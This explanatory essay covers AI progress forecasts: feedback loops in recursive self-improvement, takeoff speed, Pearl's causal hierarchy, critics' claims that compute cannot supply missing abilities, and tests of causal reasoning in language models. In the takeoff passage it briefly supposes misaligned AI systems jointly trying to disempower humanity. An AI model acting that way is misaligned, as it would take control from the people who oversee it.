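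To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period had found no clear benefit from AI, and one found that it slowed programmers down. If researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is well below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining itself, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

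The conclusion of METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) is quite sensitive to its inputs. Its figure for algorithmic efficiency, a tripling each year, comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. With Epoch AI's newer guess of tenfold a year, the return to research about doubles and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which is less than the estimated gain. Epoch AI has pointed out that analyses based on low estimates of software progress make an explosion look less likely than it is, although many of these analyses also leave out methods that work only at large scale. Research inputs are probably growing faster now too, which would raise the threshold again. In a July note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

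Feedback can also speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. The model's equations imply that when outside inputs grow steadily, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth of capability by 1/(1 − s). The three factors multiply to a loop strength of about 0.56 if one accepts the fourfold productivity gain, which would eventually make growth about 2.3 times as fast. A strength of 0.8 would make it five times as fast, and 0.9 ten times. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would correspond to a strength of about 0.47 if feedback caused all of it and had already had its full effect.

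### A jump or a steep curve

Research adds to a stock of existing methods, so a sudden increase in the pace of research makes capabilities grow faster without causing a sudden jump. If progress became ten times as fast overnight, AI would advance in the next month only as far as it would have in ten months on the old trend.

Progress could still accelerate sharply. Suppose people and AI each do part of a research project, one after the other, and AI does its part almost instantly. When AI can do 90% of the work, the project takes a tenth of the time, and when it can do 99%, a hundredth. Going from 90% to 99% therefore makes research ten times faster, just as going from zero to 90% did. Someone who judged the danger by the share of research that AI had automated would see steady progress and badly underestimate the coming speedup.

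Some accelerations would also end quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. If two processes each use half the compute and AI improves one until it needs almost none, overall efficiency doubles, and the other process then limits any further gain. A doubling equals about three and a half months of recent growth in effective compute, so even if it happened in a day, it would be a very small jump.

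Progress would also still depend on compute if new methods worked best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the training run. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms very quickly, but capability would stop rising until developers had enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because compute was growing, and might find other kinds if it stopped growing.

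Even a software intelligence explosion might not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, which requires a jump of at least ten years ahead of trend. Davidson's minimum for such an explosion, a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute, equals 4.7 years of growth at the rate in the worked example. If it happened in one year, AI would end up 3.7 years ahead of trend. A stronger explosion, with software progressing at 32 times today's pace for a full year, would bring 32 years of ordinary software progress. That would count as a discontinuity if one extrapolated the old trend in a straight line, but perhaps not if one fitted a hyperbola, as with the Royal Navy's ships.

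AI's effects on the world could be more sudden than the rise in its capability. Davidson expects deployment across the economy to take about ten years if AI remains under human control, but he thinks its impact could grow very abruptly if misaligned systems together realised that they could disempower humanity and tried to. He also applies Christiano's economic test, which counts takeoff as fast if one doubling of world output takes at least four times as long as the next. His best guess was that a couple of doublings would each take three or four times as long as the next, but he gave a chance of more than 20% that one would take over eight times as long. So the economy could accelerate too abruptly to pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even in a model with no jumps in capability.

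## What causal reasoning is, and what observation alone cannot teach

The objection from causal reasoning claims that very capable AI needs an ability that larger training runs cannot supply. If that were true, compute would also stop being the main driver of progress. The objection rests on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about the world into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argues that nobody can answer a question at one level without information from that level or a higher one. For example, a shop can't learn from its sales records what would happen if it changed its prices, because customers would react to the change.

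### Three questions about an aspirin

The three levels of Pearl's hierarchy are association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates intervention and counterfactual with an aspirin example, which also works for association.

Association is about what tends to occur together. A survey can show how likely somebody who took an aspirin today is to have had a headache. It would probably find that the two go together, because headaches are a common reason for taking aspirin, but it would not follow that aspirin causes headaches.

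Intervention is about the results of acting, such as whether a headache will go away if someone takes an aspirin. A randomised trial can show this on average, because chance decides who gets the pill.

A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose someone took an aspirin and their headache went away. No trial can directly answer whether it would have gone away anyway, because nobody can have the same headache again without the aspirin.

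Let X = 1 mean that the person takes an aspirin, and Y = 1 that the headache has gone an hour later. In Pearl's notation, the three levels are

association: P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

intervention: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

counterfactual: P(Y_(X=0) = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". The expression do(X = 1) means that somebody sets X to 1 from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. The last line is the probability that the headache would have gone away without aspirin, given that the person took aspirin and the headache went away.

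A structural causal model gives all three expressions an exact meaning. It consists of a rule for each variable, which sets its value from other variables and unobserved background factors, and a set of probabilities for those factors. To find an association, we run the rules unchanged and count the results. For an intervention, we replace the rule for X with a fixed value and leave the other rules alone. A counterfactual takes three steps, which *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) calls abduction, action and prediction. We infer the background factors from what happened, set X to its new value, and run the rules again with the same background factors.

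Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show how much the levels can differ. A quarter of their patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, and anyone who looked only at the records might recommend the drug. But only 25% would survive if everyone were given it, compared with 40% if no one were. The counterfactuals show that the doctors were choosing well. Among untreated patients, only about 2% of those who died would have lived with the drug, and about 89% of those who lived would have died with it.

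### Same observations, different effects

The researchers know the drug's true effect in this example because they wrote the rules. A learner normally has only data, and different sets of rules can produce the same data.

Suppose X and Y are both 0 in half of a set of records and both 1 in the other half. A machine could produce these records by tossing a fair coin for X and copying the result to Y. It could also toss a fair coin out of sight and copy the result to both X and Y.

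| | Y copies X | X and Y both copy a hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| Records with X = 0 and Y = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Records with X = 1 and Y = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

If Y copies X, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1. If X and Y both copy a hidden coin, setting X to 1 only breaks the link between X and the coin, so Y is still 1 half the time. Observing a billion more records would not help a learner tell which machine produced them, but ten interventions would nearly settle the question. If someone sets X to 1 ten times, Y will equal 1 every time if it copies X, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so if it copies the coin.

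### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

Experiments leave some questions open too. Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U hidden. In one machine, Y equals U. In another, Y = X xor U, which is 1 if the two coins differ and 0 if they match.

| X | U | Y if Y = U | Y if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both machines produce each combination of X and Y a quarter of the time. They also respond identically to experiments, because Y has a 50% chance of being 1 whatever value an experimenter gives X.

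Take one case in which X was 1 and Y was 0, and consider what Y would have been if X had been 0. If Y = U, then U must have been 0, so Y would still have been 0. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 1, so Y would have been 1.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical version of this example, in which X is a treatment and Y is survival. In a perfect trial, the survival rate would be 50% with or without the treatment. That could be because the treatment does nothing, or because it saves the half who would have died and kills the half who would have lived. If a treated patient dies, we can't tell from the trial whether the treatment killed them.

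This calculation assumes that U had a definite value that would have stayed the same if X had been different. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a different account for cases where the outcome is random rather than decided by a hidden factor. In those cases, what happened with X = 1 gives no information about what would have happened with X = 0. If Y depended on X in this way, the probability that Y would have been 1 with X = 0 is 0.5.

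### The causal hierarchy theorem

The coin examples are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

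An association between two variables is never enough to establish what an intervention would do, because one can always write a rival model in which a hidden common cause produces the whole pattern. Knowing the effects of interventions is also not enough to establish counterfactuals, with rare exceptions such as the machine that copies X to Y. Once experiments have shown that Y always takes whatever value somebody gives X, no hidden factor can affect Y, so the counterfactuals follow.

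More data or computing power doesn't help, because rival models agree on all the data at the lower level. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information is missing. In a family of simple models with yes-or-no variables, even after unlimited observation, the extra information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, so ten times as many variables require about a hundred times as much.

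### What the theorem does not show

The theorem applies to any learner, including a human. A person who had seen only the coin machine's records would be just as stuck as a neural network, and the drug's patient records could mislead a doctor as easily as a computer. People still learn a great deal about causes because they can experiment, hear about other people's experiments and make reasonable assumptions.

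Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem still allows causal inference from observation. Assumptions can take the place of experiments. For example, anyone who knows that X comes first and that no hidden factor affects both X and Y can conclude from the coin records that Y depends on X.

Some methods use more general assumptions. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler on a random timer both tend to occur with a wet lawn, but not with each other. If the wet lawn caused both, or if one affected the other through the lawn, rain and the sprinkler would normally occur together too. They don't, so each must be a cause of the wet lawn. *C2P* (Bagheri, Alinejad and colleagues, 2024) describes the PC algorithm, which applies this reasoning systematically. It starts by linking every pair of variables, removes the links between variables that prove to be independent, and uses patterns like the one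 in the lawn example to orient some of the remaining links. This basic form assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no two effects cancel each other out exactly. Even then, some directions remain undetermined. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, the same observations also fit a chain from Y through Z to X.

Observation can also narrow down an answer without settling it. In the drug example, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived, and they would still survive if everybody took it. Another 7.5% took it and died. So the records alone show only that between 21.5% and 92.5% of patients would survive if everybody took the drug. The true figure, 25%, is near the bottom of that range.

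Some statisticians doubt the framework. The blog review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019) denies that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. This worry seems reasonable for variables that nobody can set directly, such as a person's age, but it matters less for coins and pills.

Pearl drew a stronger conclusion about AI than the theorem supports. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes him arguing that a system stays at the level of association if it only optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data. This would seriously limit language models if their training data contained only observations, but the data contain much more.

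### Experiments in the training text

A language model does not act on anything during pretraining, but it learns from text about people who did. It reads reports of clinical trials, accounts of failed recipes, and forum threads in which a programmer changes one line and the crash stops. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results are still experimental evidence when a model reads about them instead of running the experiment. With the coin machines, one honest report that somebody set X to 1 ten times and got Y = 1 every time would be more informative than any number of observational records.

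Text also contains explicit causal claims. A model can learn from a textbook that smoking causes lung cancer without seeing any data on smokers. Critics such as Willig and others, cited by Lampinen and colleagues, reply that language models only repeat the causal knowledge in their data and should not be expected to generalise from it. Willig's group has also called language models "causal parrots".

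Recited knowledge is still useful to anyone who acts on it, but it helps less with a question nobody has studied. Text also contains many false causal claims, often because the writer mistook an association for an effect. A model that learns from text therefore has to work out which claims rest on good evidence, as a human reader does.

### Learning how to experiment from a record

Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Stanford, asked whether a system could learn to run new experiments purely from records of old ones. In their formal argument, the training records show an expert dealing with many causal systems. Each time, the expert sets every variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal. The experimental phase is the same sequence of actions every time, so a system can easily learn to imitate it. If the system repeats that sequence in a new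 situation, it will get the information it needs to work out the causal structure there.

This argument assumes a limited number of variables with no causal loops, records that include an expert's interventions, and a system that can act after training. It shows that the system could then use the results of its experiments correctly, but not that it will.

To test this, the researchers trained a transformer, purely by imitation, on systems of five variables called A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. D never affected E in training, even indirectly, but in testing the strongest influence on E always ran through D. The transformer had five steps to experiment and then had to make E as large as possible. It came close to the best achievable reward, and its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched simpler rules, including rules based on correlation. Follow-up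 tests showed that it needed to intervene during testing, not just observe.

They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Objects in the task differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature it was. The prompt contained four worked examples, but the test always used a feature that had not determined the reward in any of them. Chinchilla could generalise to the new feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

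These are toy problems. Real causal systems often have loops and far more variables, and they allow a much larger range of experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems trained by acting to generally develop more robust causal strategies than systems trained only on records. Their results are still a good answer to the claim that passive training confines a system to association, provided the records include somebody's interventions.

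### Acting and seeing what happens

Many language models now also go through reinforcement learning, so they learn from the results of their own actions. Bareinboim and colleagues classify reinforcement learning as intervention in their table of the three levels. A coding agent that edits a line, runs the program and reads the error message has set a variable and observed the effect. With the right tools, it can keep doing this after training.

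An agent can intervene only on what its tools let it change. It can rerun a program many times, but it can't give a new drug to half a city, so for questions like whether the drug works, it depends on what people have tried and reported.

Software also gives unusual access to counterfactuals. Programs that appear to behave randomly usually rely on a pseudo-random number generator, which, as Beckers notes, is deterministic. An agent could restore the program's starting state, use the same random numbers and change a single input. This holds the background factors fixed, which nobody can do with a patient who has already died.

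### What a robust agent must have learned

Lampinen and colleagues show what a system can learn under favourable conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a system must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They measure its decisions by regret, which is how far the expected score falls below the best possible score.

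They proved that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The model is exact when regret is zero, but when regret is small, its errors grow in proportion to the regret and it may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find low-regret decisions after such changes.

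A simple bet shows how choices can reveal a causal model. Suppose Y is always 0 when X is 0, and is 1 with probability q when X is 1. The agent must bet on Y without seeing X. It knows only that somebody will set X to 1 with probability p, and to 0 otherwise. The chance that Y = 1 is p × q, so a perfect agent bets on 1 whenever p × q is more than a half. If an outsider gradually raises p and the agent switches its bet at p = 0.625, then

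q = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The proof uses switching points like this one to recover all the causal links and probabilities among the variables that affect the agent's score.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision that does not change the environment, as in diagnosing a patient or classifying an image.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that changes to them can matter.
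- The agent knows what has changed, and has low regret after changes to any of the environment's variables, including random mixtures of changes.
- The task is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a variable affects the outcome but never the average score.

Telling the agent what has changed makes its job easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much as one that is told. The restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment is more serious, because it excludes most of what people mean by acting in the world. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

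The theorem also uses "learning a causal model" in a weak sense. The agent's choices must contain the same information as a causal model, but the agent does not have to store a diagram or reason through one step by step. There is some evidence that networks do build internal models. Richens and Everitt describe a small GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for boards unlike any in its training.

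The theorem supports one premise of the objection from causal reasoning, that a very robust agent needs causal knowledge. But it gives no reason to think that such an agent needs a special causal design, because the result holds for any architecture and training method. An ordinary neural network that became robust enough would have learned a causal model. A system that copes with fewer kinds of change may have learned only part of one.

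Richens and Everitt note that needing a causal model does not guarantee that training will produce one. The training data must also contain enough information to identify it. If X and Y are equal in every record, and the learner knows nothing else about the machine, even a perfect learner can't tell how to bet on Y once somebody sets X.

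## Whether more compute can supply a missing ability

A system that keeps making good decisions as its environment changes must have learned a causal model, but this does not guarantee that enough training will produce such a system. Several well-known critics of current AI doubt that it will. If they are right, developers could multiply their compute for decades without getting closer to very capable AI.

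### The objection in premises

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Very capable AI needs a certain ability, P.
2. Current methods cannot acquire P.
3. So more compute, spent on current methods, does not bring very capable AI closer.
4. So nobody can use the growth of compute to predict when or how very capable AI will arrive.

Causal reasoning is one candidate for P. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects five others from published work: building new meanings out of familiar parts, learning abstract rules, handling nested structures such as grammar, carrying lessons from one task to another, and common sense. The list leaves out arguments that AI might lack some inner feature while performing as well as a person, because such a system would transform the world anyway. The same restriction makes sense here, since a forecaster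 has no reason to care about P if a system without it could do everything that a system with it can.

The step from 2 to 3 is weaker than it looks. Laboratories use much of their compute for experiments, so more compute could help researchers find a method that does acquire P. Current methods also keep changing. Developers in 2026 use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length, which was not standard practice in 2020. So even a true claim about the methods of 2020 may be of very little use for forecasting 2030.

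### Four meanings of "cannot"

Premise 2 is ambiguous. Training can only adjust a network's weights (also called parameters), so critics might mean any of the following.

| What "cannot" might mean | What more compute would do |
|---|---|
| No setting of the weights, in a network of any size, gives P | Nothing |
| Some setting gives P, but training never finds it | Nothing |
| Training finds P, but only at a certain cost | Determine when P arrives |
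| Present models fail at P | Impossible to say |

The argument depends on one of the claims in the top two rows. Even if a setting exists, training might never find it, for two quite different reasons. One is that the data may lack the necessary information, as with the two coin machines, in which case the remedy is different data or a chance to experiment.

The other reason is that the training procedure may be unable to use information that is in the data. For example, a panel might have 50 switches and a light that comes on when an odd number of switches in some secret group are up. A small network can compute this rule. But training improves a network gradually, and a guess that is wrong about only one switch predicts the light no better than a coin toss. Training therefore gets almost no information about how to adjust the network, and there are 2^50 possible groups, about a quadrillion.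 Yet a program that treats records of the switches and light as simultaneous equations can almost always identify the group from 60 records. A better learning method would solve this problem with the same data.

If P is merely expensive, the trend in compute becomes the most useful thing a forecaster can know. Suppose P requires a training run of 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times as large as Grok 4's in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach that size in

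ln(2,000) / ln(5) ≈ 4.7 years

or around the spring of 2030. If the true cost were ten times higher, P would arrive only 1.4 years later. At 10^40 FLOP the wait would be 19 years, and spending could hardly keep growing for that long, so at some point "expensive" means much the same as "impossible".

The failure of present models is compatible with all the other claims in the table. In March 2026, a critic could have concluded from the ARC-AGI-3 scores that AI systems were unable to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, and would have been wrong within six months. Testing a series of increasingly large models is more informative, because steady improvement suggests that enough compute would produce P. If scores don't improve with size, the result is harder to interpret, since performance on some abilities may stay at chance until the model's loss falls below a threshold.

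### Whether a network could reason causally at all

In her 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Bergal asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years could be below 5%. One possible reason she listed was that neural networks can't build the causal models that human reasoning relies on. She separated fundamental worries like this one from practical ones, such as the worry that investors might stop funding AI once it had automated the few jobs that were easy to automate. She said she lacked the expertise to judge the fundamental arguments, but that there seemed to be too little evidence to establish any of them.

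Rohin Shah replied that claims of fundamental incapacity are "almost always false". Recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward as they read, are Turing-complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation a computer can. If causal reasoning is a computation, some setting of the weights performs it, though it is uncertain whether training can find that setting. Shah thought this might be very hard, because networks tend to find the simplest way of doing a task, which usually involves no general reasoning. But he expected a larger and more varied set of tasks to lead them to reason more generally, and he saw GPT-3 as the latest example. He also allowed that developers might run out of compute before that happened.

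A commenter who shared Shah's intuition corrected his premise, noting that Turing-completeness requires unlimited memory and a real network has a fixed number of bits. The correction is right but barely weakens Shah's argument, which only requires that some buildable network be large enough for the causal problems people actually face. A laptop's memory is finite too, and a network that stores 1,000 16-bit numbers has 2^16,000 possible states.

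Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer processes all of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing its next piece of text, however long the problem is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can do no more than a type of circuit whose depth stays the same as the input grows. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that they cannot solve problems in which each step depends on the one before, such as following a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

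Running a structural causal model can be a problem of this kind. If every variable is either true or false and the background factors are known, finding the effect of an intervention means applying the model's rules in order, which is the same task as evaluating a logic circuit. If the theorists' conjecture is correct, no single transformer can do this in one pass for causal models of every size.

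The limit largely disappears when the model writes out its working, because it can then read its earlier steps as input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the gain depends on the number of written steps. The transformer gains very little if that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded the same way. For the causal model, roughly one line of working per variable is enough.

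So the inability in a single pass is real, but extra inference compute removes it. These proofs establish which weight settings exist, not whether training will find them. Still, they make it very hard to defend the claim that no transformer could reason causally.

### Pearl's curve fitting

Judea Pearl originally made a claim about data. He wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data". In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that deep learning's impressive achievements "amount to just curve fitting", but that he was very impressed because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He proposed giving machines an explicit model of their environment.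 He thought people would program such models within perhaps ten years, and that machines would later propose and test their own.

In 2023 Pearl withdrew part of the claim. Asked about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said he had had to reconsider his proof because it ignored the possibility that the training text might itself contain causal information. He had tested ChatGPT with a question from *The Book of Why*, his 2018 book with Mackenzie. A captain signals, two riflemen shoot and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? ChatGPT first warned that shooting people is dangerous, but after more prompting it answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway, which Pearl graded A+. This is weak evidence of reasoning because the answer appears in a well-known book.

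When Mackenzie asked whether AI was still on the lowest level of the hierarchy, Pearl said that level's restrictions "do not hold anymore" for systems trained on text. He still said ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. If someone gave it a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad, he expected they would have to prompt it again from scratch. This is a claim about how one system fails, which is much weaker than a theorem about data. How much it shows also depends on which system he tried, and a contributor to the forum discussion *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* complains that the interview leaves this unclear.

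Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A machine that has played many chess games can learn that one move wins more often than another, but he said it could infer nothing about a third, untried move or about the effect of combining two actions. That is true of a program that keeps a separate score for every move, but it is doubtful for a neural network, which learns a general way of scoring moves and has to apply it to new positions.

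He still thinks language models will not lead to AGI, and explaining why was one topic of his January 2026 interview with Harris (2026), *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. But he also told Mackenzie that AGI needs other abilities besides causal reasoning, including vision and language.

### Marcus and Davis on common sense

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, has many complaints about it, and causality is one of them. The AI Impacts list cites his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* for six separate arguments, including that networks need large amounts of data and lack innate knowledge. In the title of the section on causality, Marcus claims that deep learning "thus far" cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation. Taken literally, this describes the systems of 2018 and does not predict what larger ones will do.

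Marcus identifies common sense as the missing ability in Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019). He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis developed this view in the book *Rebooting AI*, which, according to InfoQ's *Book Review*, proposes giving programs a large body of general knowledge in symbolic form. This calls for a different kind of design, so Marcus seems to believe that scale alone will fail.

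When asked what stood between current AI and human-level AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis named three problems and did not mention causality. He said nobody knew how to give computers a basic understanding of the world or how to represent the meaning of what they read and see, and there was no good theory of learning. He did not think the field was even aiming at these problems. Once it was, he expected solutions to take decades, and he would be surprised by human-level AI within 50 years.

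His argument is therefore mainly about the direction of research, and he did not prove that networks trained on enough data could not pick up common sense along the way. He said he would be impressed by, for example, a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it.

Davis was one of the five researchers who seemed to Bergal to expect no discontinuity. She cites the other four in support of this but not Davis, so his view on takeoff is less certain than his view on methods. If her impression is right, one of the firmest believers in a missing ability did not expect a discontinuity.

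### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun is a different sort of critic, because he helped to invent deep learning and still relies on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 to found the company Advanced Machine Intelligence. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion, and quotes him as saying that large language models are becoming really good at writing code but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

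LeCun explains why in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google. They discuss three limitations, which are different kinds of claims.

One objection concerns what the models learn to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, trains one network to summarise the scene and another to predict the next summary, leaving out whatever can't be predicted. The objection is therefore limited to one training method on one kind of data.

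LeCun also argues that language models lack a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He describes this as a causal model, so his objection overlaps here with Pearl's. A system with a world model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. LeCun says a "pure" language model does no such search. He accepts that some systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best, but he considers this primitive and says these systems are no longer pure language models. The qualification matters because a forecast about AI has to cover whatever developers build, including these systems.

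His remaining complaint is that covering unusual questions becomes "ridiculously expensive". Experts can write model answers for common questions, but there are endless unusual ones. Cheaper chips would not reduce this expense, because it is for human labour.

LeCun is more optimistic than Pearl about what observation can teach. He notes that astronomers can't move planets but still arrived at models that are "kind of causal" once they found a good way to represent the solar system. In his view, the main obstacle is finding the right representation, and a lack of experiments matters less.

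He has a separate argument about text. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, sets out his sums. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

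child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child's and the model's data totals are nearly equal, so the quantity of data can't explain the difference between them. LeCun's conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI therefore has to rest on what sight teaches that text leaves out. But people who have been blind from birth reach human-level intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. They do touch things and move around, so LeCun could still be right that some contact with the physical world is necessary. That would count against training on text alone, but not against training larger networks on video or on robots' experience.

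LeCun told Manyika that a few conceptual breakthroughs are needed and that the problem is "not a question of scaling up". He argued mostly from what pure language models do badly and from what he believes human intelligence consists of, and he offered no proof that scaling would fail.

### How earlier claims have fared

Claims that AI lacks a language ability have often become outdated. Pearl revised his claim within five years. People now commonly use language models to read a simple story and answer questions about it, which would have impressed Davis in 2019. The AI Impacts list gives two examples of tasks that researchers had failed to automate for decades, open-ended question answering and skilled control of a robot arm. Language models now do the first routinely. Progress in the physical world looks slower, and LeCun still thinks current systems understand it far less well than animals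 do.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2017 that recurrent networks were bad at combining familiar words in new ways, a weakness that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had attributed in 1988 to neural networks in general. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks that required this skill, and it did about as well as people on their test, though it still failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on. The obstacle was largely the training data, and they overcame it without a new kind of network or vastly more compute.

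Adam Gleave's list of roadblocks comes closest to testing whether more compute is enough. It included memory, transfer between tasks, the need for huge numbers of examples, and the step from simulations to the real world. He told AI Impacts it was "somewhat plausible" that the algorithms of 2019 would do a lot better on these problems with 10,000 times the compute. The training compute of frontier language models has since grown by about that factor. Transfer between tasks has improved enormously, since a single model can now write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine. Models still need huge numbers of examples. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 150,000 years to read a training set of 20 trillion words. But developers also changed their methods during this period, so nobody can attribute the improvement to compute alone.

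Gleave's estimate of 10 to 20% covered only small variants of 2019 techniques. He gave 40 to 50% on a looser definition, which required that a typical researcher from 2019 could understand a doctoral thesis describing AGI without too much work. That definition allows for completely new algorithms but not for a deep theoretical discovery. Much of what has happened since fits it. For example, reasoning models combine transformers with reinforcement learning, and a researcher in 2019 would have known both.

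This record is a reason to doubt any argument that runs from a present failure to a permanent one, but predictions of success have a poor record too, so it is not a reason to be confident that current methods are enough. AI Impacts cites the philosopher David Chalmers on the many researchers who wrongly expected the methods of their day to reach human-level AI. Gleave made a similar point about symbolic AI, expert systems and Bayesian methods, each fashionable for a time. He thought it would be surprising if the current approach happened to be the right one.

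The record is also biased, because people notice when a model does something a famous critic called impossible and pay less attention to abilities that stay missing. Vague claims last longest, since a critic who says that AI lacks "understanding" can always ask for a harder demonstration. Pearl's remark about inoculations is more useful because anyone can take a causal problem a model has solved, change the story but keep the structure, and check whether the model still gets it right.

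## What tests of causal reasoning in language models have found

Researchers have run many versions of the test that Pearl's inoculation example suggests. They replace familiar terms with nonsense words, or present the same problem as a formula, a story and a piece of code. Results depend heavily on the task. Some tests only require the model to recall a known fact, such as that smoking causes cancer. Others require it to calculate the effect of an action from causal links stated in the question. The hardest require it to run experiments to find out what causes what.

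### Recalling known causes

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one caused the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time on the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of about a hundred such problems. Earlier methods, which use the variables' measurements and ignore their names, scored at least 13 percentage points lower.

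The collection had been public for years, and Kıcıman's group found that the models could reproduce parts of it from memory. This is less of a problem than usual because the test measures recall anyway, but GPT-4 had not worked out anything from data. A human score would mean little, because people wrote the answer key from their own knowledge.

In a 2023 paper, Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts without a causal model of the world behind them. They rejected the idea that scale would change this. Their own tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

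If they are right, a model should fail when there is no fact to recite. Open-ended "what if" questions partly test this, because their answers draw on known facts but may never have been written down. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) graded models' answers on their causal structure and how much they covered. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, though every model was far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. Questions that use nonsense words are a stricter test, because they leave nothing to recall.

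### Calculating from a stated causal graph

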